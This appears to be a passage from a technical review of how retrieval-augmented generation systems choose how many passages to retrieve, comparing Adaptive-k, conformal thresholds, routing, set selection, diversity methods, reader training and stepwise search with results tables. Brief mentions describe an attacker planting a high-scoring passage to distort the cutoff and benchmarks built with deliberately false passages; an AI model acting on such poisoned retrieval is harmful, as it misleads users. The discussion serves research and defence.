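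An older rule gives a less clear cutoff for the same list. *Adaptive Document Retrieval for Deep Question Answering* (2018) scales the scores to add up to 1 and adds documents while the running total stays below a threshold. For this list, the scaled scores range only from 0.195 to 0.138. A threshold of 0.7 gives k = 3, and six equal scores would give k = 4, so the rule acts much like a fixed k when scores are this close together.

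Taguchi and colleagues add two safeguards to Adaptive-k. They ignore gaps in the bottom 10% of the list, where a cut would keep nearly every passage, and they keep five extra passages after the cut in case it comes too early. In the six-passage example, this would restore every passage below the gap, so the method only makes sense for long lists.

Adaptive-k works poorly when the scores fall smoothly. With scores of 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64, the largest drop is 0.04, after the third score, and the rest are 0.03, so the rule gives k = 3. If the third score were 0.72, it would give k = 2. Differences this small are almost no guide to which passages are relevant.

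It can also cut off the evidence for a second reasoning step. If a question asks where a film's director was born, passages about the film match the question well. The director's biography may share few words with the question and rank low, as *EAGR* (2026) points out. A clear gap after the film passages would then look like the end of the relevant material.

Taguchi and colleagues tested five readers on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with about 110,000 tokens of text per question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for Adaptive-k and for fixed token budgets.

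| Reader | Adaptive-k | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.7 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.3 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74.0 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.3 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

On these questions, Adaptive-k matched or outperformed only the smallest fixed budget, although the paper's abstract says that it matches or outperforms fixed-k baselines. A fixed budget of 5,000 tokens did better than Adaptive-k for all five reader models. GPT-4o's largest loss was on HotpotQA, where it scored 63 with Adaptive-k and 76 with a fixed 10,000 tokens. HotpotQA questions need evidence from two articles, and Adaptive-k found only 71% of the evidence, compared with 89% for the 10,000-token budget.

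Adaptive-k also varied its choice very little here. On HotpotQA, it kept seven or eight passages out of 1,000, less than 1% of the text, including the five extra passages it adds for every question. Its prompts averaged about 930 tokens, so it gave much the same result as a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens.

Adaptive-k adapted much more on HoloBench, whose questions ask for complete lists, such as all the colleges in California with over 10,000 students. Taguchi and colleagues varied the amount of relevant text from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens out of about 100,000. Adaptive-k found 66% to 76% of the relevant text across this range, while the share found by retrieving a fixed 5,000 tokens fell from 52% to 8% as the amount of relevant text grew.

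Even so, GPT-4o averaged 37.3 with Adaptive-k and 38.6 with a fixed 25,000 tokens. The fixed budget scored slightly better on both kinds of question and used less text on average. With only 90 test questions, the difference in average scores is probably noise. Taguchi and colleagues argue, fairly, that nobody knows the best budget in advance. Adaptive-k's main advantage was that it used about a twentieth as much text on the simple questions.

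The choice of embedding model can make Adaptive-k fail. When Taguchi and colleagues replaced the embedding model BGE with GTE, the share of evidence that Adaptive-k found on HotpotQA fell from 71% to 5.5%, but on HoloBench, GTE worked better than BGE. Taguchi and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write a passage with an unusually high score, which would create a false gap in the scores.

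Some newer rules use more information than one list of scores. *ViSAR* (2026), which retrieves page images, chooses k, up to a limit the user sets, by comparing how similar the selected pages are to each other and to the pages left out.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction calculates the threshold from labelled examples. Chakraborty and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Collect n snippets that are known to be relevant to their questions.
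2. Give each one a score A that is lower for a better match, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. Choose α, the share of relevant snippets that the system may lose. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold τ.
4. For a new question, keep every retrieved snippet with a score of τ or lower.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th-lowest score. If a new relevant snippet comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than τ. In general,

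$$P(\text{snippet kept} \mid \text{snippet relevant}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The system never sets k directly. It keeps however many snippets pass, which may be two for one question and thirty for another.

This guarantee assumes that the examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Calibrating a system on news and then using it on contracts breaks this assumption. The labels also have to be consistent. In this test, Llama 3.3 70B produced the labels, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand.

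The guarantee also holds only on average. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) notes that such averages allow large variation between cases, so the filter might keep 99% of the relevant snippets for easy questions and 60% for hard ones. The guarantee also applies to single snippets, while the four-step question needs four. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of keeping each one, it keeps all four only 66% of the time. To keep all four 90% of the time, it would have to keep each one about 97.4% of the time.

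Chakraborty and colleagues tested two ways of scoring snippets, by embedding similarity and by a relevance rating from GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers. The table shows how much text each filter removed and an F1 score for the facts in the answers.

| Share of relevant snippets to keep | Embedding: text removed | Embedding: F1 | GPT-4o: text removed | GPT-4o: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.69 | 0% | 0.69 |
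| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

Both filters removed a lot of text without clearly harming the answers. The small gains at 95% and 90% passed the paper's significance test, but the test set had only 740 snippets, or fewer than 20 questions at around 42 snippets each.

The paper also compares the filters with a fixed k. Keeping the top 30 snippets for every question removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. The embedding filter removed slightly more text and kept at least 90% of the relevant snippets. Another of the paper's results casts doubt on this advantage for choosing k by question. The uncalibrated threshold of 0.50 removed 35% of the text, the same amount as the embedding filter, but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. The embedding filter is also a single similarity threshold,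 so if both used the same embeddings, they should have kept about the same snippets. The paper may have averaged over questions in one case and over snippets in the other. The figure for k = 30 could also have been averaged differently from the embedding filter's.

A later paper supports the view that calibration doesn't select better evidence than careful tuning. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds one set of evidence that supports a claim and another that refutes it. Its method balanced coverage and set size as well as a tuned fixed threshold did, and added a formal guarantee. According to the paper, the method fails on new kinds of data unless it is recalibrated, and no threshold can make up for missing evidence or an unreliable scorer.

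### Routing questions by difficulty

Before retrieving anything, Adaptive-RAG uses a small language model to assign each question to one of three difficulty levels. The reader model answers the easiest questions without retrieval, moderate ones after a single retrieval, and the hardest through repeated rounds of retrieval and reasoning.

To get training labels without human annotators, Jeong and colleagues ran all three strategies on each question and labelled it with the simplest one that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they assigned the middle level to questions from single-step datasets and the hardest level to those from multi-step datasets. These labels are noisy because a lucky guess makes a hard question look easy, and a multi-step dataset may contain questions that one passage can answer. The classifier picked the labelled level only about 55% of the time, compared with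 33% for random guessing among three equally common levels.

Jeong and colleagues report that Adaptive-RAG is more accurate and efficient overall than earlier adaptive methods, using GPT-3.5 and two FLAN-T5 models as readers. But it only chooses how many times to retrieve. The number of passages per retrieval is fixed, so it would still give five passages to a moderate question that needs one.

The reader can also do the routing. SELF-ROUTE, which Taguchi and colleagues used for comparison, gives the reader the top 5,000 tokens and asks whether it can answer. If not, the reader gets the entire text. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 80.7% this way on the three sets of factual questions, about the same as with its best fixed budget. GPT-4o averaged 73.0%, which was worse than with the top 5,000 tokens alone (76.3%), because it did poorly with the entire text (50.3%).

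SELF-ROUTE did worse on questions that ask for complete lists. With GPT-4o as the reader, the share of relevant text it found fell from 66% to 22% as the amount of relevant text grew. The reader apparently classified partial lists as sufficient. Nothing in a partial list shows that entries are missing, so this seems hard to fix with a better prompt.

### Training a model to choose the passages

A reranker normally returns a fixed number of passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses the term "dynamic reranking" for methods that vary this number by question.

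*DynamicRAG* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a reranker on the quality of the answers that the reader produces from its selections. The reranker first learns to imitate an expert model's selections. It then proposes several selections for each question, and the reader answers from each one. The reward for each selection combines exact match, similarity to the reference answer, brevity and a language model's judgment. Further training makes the selection with the highest reward more likely and the one with the lowest reward less likely.

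With Llama 3 8B, DynamicRAG scored 48.4 on Natural Questions and 36.7 on HotpotQA, compared with 37.5 and 28.7 for the same model with an ordinary reranker. However, DynamicRAG also trained its reader, and its reranker chose from up to 45 candidates while the baselines received the top ten. RankRAG, which uses a fixed number of passages and more training data, scored 50.6 and 35.3.

The values of k that DynamicRAG chose raise more doubt about whether varying k mattered. Sun and colleagues capped k at 15. The reranker mostly chose 14 or 15 passages before the reward training and 12 to 14 afterwards. The reward favours short answers but has no term for the number of passages, so it did little to encourage smaller values of k. The paper doesn't test the same trained reranker with k fixed at 13, which would show whether varying k helped. The results are better evidence for training a reranker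 on answer quality than for choosing k by question.

The retriever in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) learns to set an upper and a lower limit on similarity scores for each question, based on all the scores for that question. It can therefore leave out passages at the top of the ranking as well as at the bottom, which might help when the top ranks include hard distractors. A version that decided on each passage separately failed to find a good balance, probably because there are too many possible combinations of passages.

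Set selection drops the ranking. Song and Lee (2026) explain in *Retrieving a Set, Not Independent Passages* that scoring passages one at a time fails when a passage's value depends on which others are present. A director's biography, for example, is useful only together with the passage that names the director.

*Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a selector called SetR. It takes the question and the top 20 candidate passages, lists the pieces of information the answer requires, finds the passages that supply each piece, and chooses a set that covers them all. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 40,000 example selections produced by GPT-4o.

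The table compares SetR with RankZephyr, a reranker that the researchers retrained on the same base model as SetR, with labels from the same teacher model. Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training, wrote all the answers. Scores are percentages, measuring accuracy for MultiHop-RAG and exact match for the other datasets.

| Method | Average number of passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MultiHop-RAG |
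|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever only | 5 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Retrained RankZephyr | 5 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 8.6 | 43.9 |
| SetR, without written reasoning | 3.4 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 46.2 |
| SetR, full version | 2.9 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 10.8 | 47.1 |

SetR beat the reranker on all four sets with about 40% fewer passages. Both used the same base model and teacher, so those can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues also varied the number of passages for the rerankers and report that SetR stayed ahead, so a smaller fixed k, such as k = 3, doesn't seem to account for the whole gain.

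SetR's advantage came mostly from leaving passages out. On MultiHop-RAG, its recall was about the same as that of GPT-4o used as a reranker (0.367 compared with 0.360), but its precision was higher (0.227 compared with 0.180). This fits the evidence that distractors harm small readers. A reader that tolerates surplus passages would probably gain less, and these tests used only one reader, from 2024.

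The version that lists its chosen passages without writing out its reasoning did nearly as well as the full version and wrote about 11 tokens per HotpotQA question instead of 317. It also cut the reader's prompt from 1,426 tokens to 461. Neither version can recover evidence that the retriever left out of the top 20, which is a serious limit for questions with several steps.

SetR learns from sets of passages that GPT-4o selected. *OptiSet* (2026) instead samples several sets and trains on the one that leads the reader model to assign the highest probability to the correct answer, so the selector can adapt to a particular reader model.

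### Leaving out repetition

Two passages can each be relevant and still add little together, because they say the same thing. Carbonell and Goldstein proposed the standard remedy, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), in 1998. It picks passages one at a time, and each time takes the passage d with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d, q) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\,\text{sim}(d, s)$$

where q is the question, S is the set already chosen, and λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty.

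Suppose MMR has picked a first passage and λ is 0.7. A near-copy of that passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.95 to the first passage, so it scores 0.56 − 0.285 = 0.275. A different passage has similarities of 0.61 and 0.30, so it scores 0.427 − 0.09 = 0.337. MMR picks the different passage, although that passage is less similar to the question.

MMR ranks passages but doesn't set k, so it needs a stopping rule. *PACE-Mem* (2026) notes that a cut-off based on the original ranking can't reflect how a passage's novelty changes as the system selects others. Its method applies the cut-off to the MMR order instead.

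Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested whether repetition is as useless to a language model as it is to a person. They used 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models could not know the answers from training. GPT-4o could answer each question from any one of its documents. Each prompt contained one to five documents, which were exact copies, paraphrases of one document, or documents from different genres such as news and blogs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

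| Reader | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases barely changed the results, while documents from other genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points. When a collection contains near-duplicates, k therefore overstates how much evidence the reader gets. For example, ten chunks that include six versions of the same press release provide about five useful ones.

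Ross and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose only because the added documents stated the answer more plainly. On 252 questions where no document contained the wording of the answer, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with documents from five genres. They conclude that the gain comes from diversity, not from better information.

The results by genre suggest another explanation. With a single document, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly from an encyclopedia article but 61.9% from a social media post. The five-genre prompts always included an encyclopedia article. Gemma 3 12B answered 82.4% correctly from an encyclopedia article alone, slightly more than from all five genres together. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gain may come from including one document that is easy to read. A wider mix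 of sources would still be worthwhile, since a retriever can't easily tell which document will be easy to read.

Penalising similarity can worsen the ranking for questions with several steps. In Cai and Zafarani's tests (*Less can be More*, 2026), MMR and a newer diversity method called Dartboard often ranked the evidence lower than the retriever's original order did. The documents needed to answer such a question are often about related things, so the penalty pushes some of them down.

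Cai and Zafarani's alternative, PACE, rewards a document for covering parts of the question that the chosen documents don't yet cover. It describes each text by its weight on many separate dimensions of meaning. The coverage of a set S is

$$C(S) = \sum_{j} q_j \cdot \max_{i \in S}\left(d_{ij}\sqrt{r_i}\right)$$

where qⱼ and dᵢⱼ are the weights of the question and document i on dimension j, and rᵢ is the document's relevance. PACE repeatedly adds the document that raises C the most. A copy of a chosen document raises it by nothing, because the maximum stays the same on every dimension. The director's biography raises it by covering the birthplace, even if it resembles the article about the film.

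PACE also raises rᵢ for documents that resemble the best-ranked candidates, which helps the biography in another way. The amount a document adds to C can only shrink as the set grows, so choosing the best document at each step guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible coverage. High coverage under this formula doesn't guarantee that the documents answer the question.

Among HotpotQA questions whose evidence was all in the retriever's top 100, PACE's first 20 documents contained all the evidence for 77%, compared with 53% for Dartboard's. The final five documents chosen by a reranker contained all the evidence for 60.3% of questions when the reranker received PACE's top 20, and for 41.1% when it received all 100 in the original order.

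Cai and Zafarani attribute this gain to a shorter, richer list of candidates. But PACE did just as well (60.8%) when it forwarded 80 of the 100 candidates, and removing only 20 low-ranked documents can hardly add 20 points. According to the paper, PACE can also reorder the reranker's output, and this second pass probably accounts for most of the improvement.

PACE uses the same k for every question, always giving the reader five documents. It varies how many candidates the reranker processes, depending on how busy the servers are. This is relevant to choosing k because a better order lets a smaller k include the same evidence. The experiments measured evidence and response time but not the accuracy of the answers.

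## Can the harm be reduced without retrieving less?

The harm can be partly reduced without retrieving less, by filtering the passages, training the reader on misleading ones, splitting the passages among several calls, or searching in steps. Each method has raised scores in experiments, but each also has a drawback, such as lost evidence, weaker use of good passages, or many times the computing time. Most of the evidence comes from small or older readers, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably benefit less.

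### Filtering before the reader sees the text

A reranker lets a system retrieve many chunks but give the language model only the highest-ranked ones, though it requires an extra pass over every candidate. The benefit depends on the retriever. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, reranking helped far less with BGE than with the weaker BM25.

Compression removes text from within the passages. *RECOMP* (2023) trains one model to pick out useful sentences and another to write a short summary of the retrieved documents. *Provence* (2025) uses a single model to rerank passages and delete their irrelevant sentences.

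Any filter can also delete the evidence. Let R be the recall of the wide search and s the share of questions with retrieved evidence that still have it after filtering. If a′ and b′ are the reader's accuracy on the shorter prompt with and without the evidence, then

$$\text{accuracy after filtering} = R\,s\,a' + (1 - R\,s)\,b'$$

Suppose a filter cuts 50 chunks to five for the invented fragile and sturdy readers used earlier. For the fragile reader, filtering beats reading all 50 chunks if s is above about 74%. It beats that reader's best unfiltered setting, ten chunks, only if s is above about 86%. Taking the retriever's top five chunks already gives an s of 85%, so the filter has to do better than that. For the sturdy reader, s has to be above 97%, so a filter that helps a fragile reader can easily harm a sturdy one.

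In *Finding What Matters*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well short notes can replace passages. Their system, KAIR, searches in steps, and the reader model (Qwen2.5-7B in the results below) writes notes on the retrieved passages. The table shows the average F1 on four sets of multi-step questions when the final prompt contained the passages, the notes, or both.

| Form of the notes | Passages only | Notes only | Both |
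|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 41.2 | 43.0 | 46.8 |
| Keywords | 40.9 | 35.2 | 45.9 |
| Separate facts | 42.4 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| Keywords and the relations between them | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.8 |

The reader did slightly better with notes that stated facts or relations than with the much longer passages they replaced. Notes that were only keywords lost too much information. In every row of the table, the reader did best with both notes and passages, so even the good notes left out something useful. A model stronger than the 7-billion-parameter one that took these notes might leave out less.

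### Training the reader on noisy prompts

Ordinary training does not specifically teach a model to find the evidence among misleading passages. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) tried an early remedy, training models with one relevant or irrelevant passage per prompt, according to Jin and colleagues, who extended the idea to 40 passages.

Researchers trained Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples, split equally among Google search questions, conversations about Wikipedia topics, claims to verify, and multiple-choice exam questions. Each example contained a question, the top 40 passages retrieved by e5, and the right answer, but no labels showing which passages were useful. On nine question sets not used in training, the trained models were more accurate than chat models given retrieved passages without this training. Their accuracy also generally changed less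 as the number of passages grew.

Another version trains the readers to explain which passages led to an answer before giving it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given the right answers, wrote the explanations they learned from. This worked better than training on answers alone. When asked which English chemist discovered the most elements, the Gemma chat model answered William Hyde Wollaston, and the model trained on answers alone answered William Ramsay. The model trained to write explanations gave the correct answer, Humphry Davy, and cited a passage that credits him with nine. The explanations make each answer slower, and Jin and colleagues raised the output limit from 32 to 256 tokens to fit them.

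However, training did not stop accuracy from falling at large k. The table shows Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on Natural Questions, in percent, after answer-only training with different numbers of examples.

| Passages in the prompt | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 62.9 |
| 30 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
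| 40 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |

Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 200,000 examples raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points at every k. But the model trained on the larger set still lost about 3 points between 20 and 40 passages, nearly the same as the model trained on the smaller one. This drop is unlikely to come from a lack of training on long prompts, since the standard training examples had 40 passages each.

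This training can also slightly weaken a model's other abilities. When Jin and colleagues added 50,000 of these examples to general chat training, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 56.9% to 60.3%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 5.90 to 5.60. The benefit depends partly on the retriever. A model trained on BM25 passages adapted better to Contriever, and one trained on e5 passages adapted better to BGE. Training on a mixture of BM25 and e5 passages worked best with all four retrievers.

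Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training material. They trained two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. For the "hard" training set, they used the most distracting passages they could retrieve or generate. Half of these prompts also contained a relevant passage, and the rest only distractors. The table shows accuracy in percent on WebQA, a question set not used in training.

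| Training passages | Llama-3.2-3B: all | Llama-3.2-3B: evidence present | Llama-3.2-3B: evidence missing | Llama-3.1-8B: all | Llama-3.1-8B: evidence present | Llama-3.1-8B: evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.9 | 54.4 | 21.4 | 40.6 | 53.8 | 19.0 |
| Retriever's top five | 42.1 | 55.1 | 20.7 | 48.0 | 59.9 | 28.4 |
| Top five after reranking | 41.3 | 54.1 | 20.3 | 48.6 | 59.6 | 30.4 |
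| Hard | 49.7 | 58.7 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 36.8 |

After training with hard distractors, the smaller model reached 49.7%, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary retrieved passages. The largest gains came on prompts without evidence, where the model relies mostly on parametric knowledge. When the evidence was present, the larger model did no better on WebQA than it did after ordinary training, and it did 2 to 4 points worse on Natural Questions and PopQA. Training with hard distractors therefore does little for the larger model's main problem at large k, which is losing correct answers when the evidence is already in the prompt.

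The test also favours hard training in two ways. About a third of the test prompts were built in the same way as the hard training prompts. Half of the hard training prompts lacked evidence but still had the right answer as the target, so they trained the models to answer from memory as well as to ignore distractors. This could make the models less likely to abstain, an effect that plain accuracy does not measure.

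### Learning when to overrule a passage

Handling contradictions requires different training, because the model sometimes has to reject a passage that clearly answers the question. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* describes Knowledgeable-R1, which does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. If a false passage misleads the model every time, all the answers get a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

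Knowledgeable-R1 also has the model answer without the passages, and then puts both kinds of answer in one pool. An answer with reward R gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean reward of the pool}}{\text{standard deviation of the pool}}$$

Suppose all four answers given with the passages are wrong, while three of the four from memory are correct. The mean reward is 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.3. Training then makes those answers more likely even when the prompt includes the false passage. If the answers from memory do worse, the method can reduce their penalty so that the model does not stop using its memory altogether.

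The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions from ConFiQA, a benchmark that includes deliberately false passages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Correct passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 13.5 |
| GRPO | 77.6 | 26.9 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 | 43.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method causes no degradation when the passages are accurate. That is true compared with the untrained model, but Knowledgeable-R1 scored lower than GRPO on these questions, by 2.5 points with Qwen and 4.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B. On these figures, it is a better choice than GRPO only if more than about 13% of questions come with false passages for Qwen, or about 24% for Llama.

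The gains were smaller with ordinary distractors. With Knowledgeable-R1, Qwen's accuracy was 31.5% on HotpotQA and 12.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 27.9% and 11.8% with GRPO. The experiments used about five passages per prompt and did not vary how many were false, so they don't show whether the method would keep accuracy from falling when more passages are retrieved.

### Reading passages in separate calls

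If distractors do harm because they share a prompt with the evidence, a system can put them in different prompts. Fusion-in-Decoder processes passages separately but combines them before it writes an answer. If a system instead calls the model once for each prompt, the model writes a complete response to each, and the system has to combine the responses afterwards.

MADAM-RAG, the debate method that Wang, Prasad and colleagues tried on RAMDocs, keeps the documents apart. It gained less than 2 points there, which suggests that doing so does not solve the problem of deciding which answers to keep.

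*The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared one prompt of 24 passages with twelve prompts of two passages each. The main tests used small language models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and questions with several right answers. The score was the share of right answers that appeared in at least one response.

| Passages per call | Calls | Different passages read | Share of right answers found |
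|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.253 |
| 24, the same each time | 12 | 24 | 0.336 |
| 2, the same each time | 12 | 2 | 0.257 |
| 2, new each time | 12 | 24 | 0.397 |
| 24, new each time | 12 | 288 | 0.421 |

The paper emphasises the gain of 0.144 from replacing one wide call with twelve narrow ones. But twelve responses have twelve chances to include a right answer, and the scoring doesn't penalise wrong ones. A system that gave twelve different names for a question with one right answer would get full marks if one name was right.

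A fairer comparison is between the two settings that made twelve calls with the same 24 passages. Reading the passages together scored 0.336, and reading them separately scored 0.397. Since the evidence and the number of attempts were the same, the difference of about 0.06 favours separate reading. On that basis, the remaining 0.08 or so of the gain came from the extra attempts.

Larger readers had similar gains over a single wide call, of 0.134 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.138 for Qwen2.5-32B. Those gains also include the benefit of extra attempts. Making twelve calls was much slower in one test, taking 17.5 seconds compared with 1.7 seconds for a single wide call.

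The experiment doesn't combine the twelve responses into one answer. If only one of the twelve pairs contains the evidence, and the reader answers 30% of the other eleven prompts when it should abstain, the system has about three wrong answers and at most one right answer. A majority vote would fail if two of the wrong answers agreed.

Separate calls also work poorly for some questions. On HotpotQA, which needs two facts, widening a single call from 2 to 24 passages raised the score by 0.333. Two passages rarely include both facts, and facts ranked second and ninth never share a two-passage prompt. With twelve calls, the advantage of wide prompts disappeared. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the calls assembling the two facts between them. But the final answer often appears in just one passage, so one of the twelve responses could name it without connecting the facts.

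Their full system chooses the passages for each call according to what earlier responses used. To measure how much a response y depended on passage d, it removes d from the prompt C and calculates how much less likely the same response becomes:

$$a(d) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\log p(y \mid q, C) - \log p(y \mid q, C \setminus \{d\})\right]$$

Here q is the question and |y| is the length of the response in tokens. With five calls of five passages each, this selection method found 30.0% of the right answers using about 11 different passages, while moving down the ranking found 30.3% using 25. The method therefore needed fewer passages but did not find more answers, and its measurements require additional passes through the model.

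### Searching in steps

A single search works poorly when the question does not name what the system needs to find. In one example from *Finding What Matters*, the question is when the British rock band behind the song "Lost!" was formed. The first search returned a passage naming Coldplay as the band, but nothing about when Coldplay formed. It also returned a distractor that contained a plausible year. That passage was about an English band called Nirvana, which formed in London in 1965.

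In KAIR, the model noted that "Lost!" is a song by Coldplay, judged the evidence insufficient, and wrote a new question about when Coldplay formed. The second search found the answer, 1996. The final prompt contained the passages from both searches and the updated notes.

KAIR retrieves five documents per search and searches at most four times, so the reader gets no more than 20 documents. The table compares KAIR with a single search, using Qwen2.5-7B and the average F1 on the same four question sets as before.

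| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One search, 5 documents | 32.3 |
| One search, 10 documents | 35.5 |
| One search, 15 documents | 36.2 |
| One search, 20 documents | 35.8 |
| Up to four searches, no notes | 38.8 |
| Up to four searches, notes used only to guide the searches | 42.0 |
| Up to four searches, notes also in the final prompt | 47.8 |

Searching in steps added 3 points over retrieving 20 documents in one search, and the notes added another 9. Most of KAIR's gain therefore came from the notes, which led to better searches and helped the reader model use the results. A stepwise system that only accumulates passages should gain much less. The share of questions with the right document retrieved also rose little after the second search, so later searches add mostly irrelevant text.

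Llama 3.1 8B showed similar gains, but there is reason to be cautious about its scores. Its exact-match score on the 125-question Bamboogle set was 30.91%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives that percentage. Both 17 out of 55 and 34 out of 110 do, so the score may not cover all the questions.

KAIR is also slow. On a sample of 100 MuSiQue questions with Qwen2.5-7B, it took 1,208 seconds, compared with 583 for Search-R1 and 236 for the fastest stepwise method. KAIR used all four searches on 62% of the MuSiQue questions. It was more accurate than Search-R1, which had an average F1 of 38.6.

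There is less evidence on newer search agents, which search in steps. The *VikingRAG* results showed that someone still has to choose k for each search. Early errors can also affect later steps. If an agent accepts a false answer to the first part of a question, as Search-R1 often did with the planted answers in *RAG-Stress*, it will then search for the wrong thing.

### How much the strongest readers could gain

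The training experiments used models of up to 14 billion parameters and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the KAIR experiments used models of 7 and 8 billion. The tests of separate calls used models of up to 32 billion parameters, or 70 billion for MADAM-RAG. These experiments don't measure how much the remedies would help the best reader models of 2026.

Tests of newer models give a rough limit on how much filtering can help. In *VELD-QA*, surplus pages lowered the scores of the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra by only about 3 points, so even a perfect filter could recover no more than that. Arjmandi's cuts likewise made no clear difference to Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

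A real filter would do worse because it would sometimes remove the evidence. The same *VELD-QA* readers scored about 37 points lower when the gold page was missing, so a filter that removed it for about 8% of questions would cancel the whole gain.

Separate reading looks more promising for these models. In *VELD-QA*, they were the ones that clearly gained from reading whole documents instead of three pages, with longer documents split into batches. But the study did not compare the batches with a single long prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the text and how much from the extra pages.
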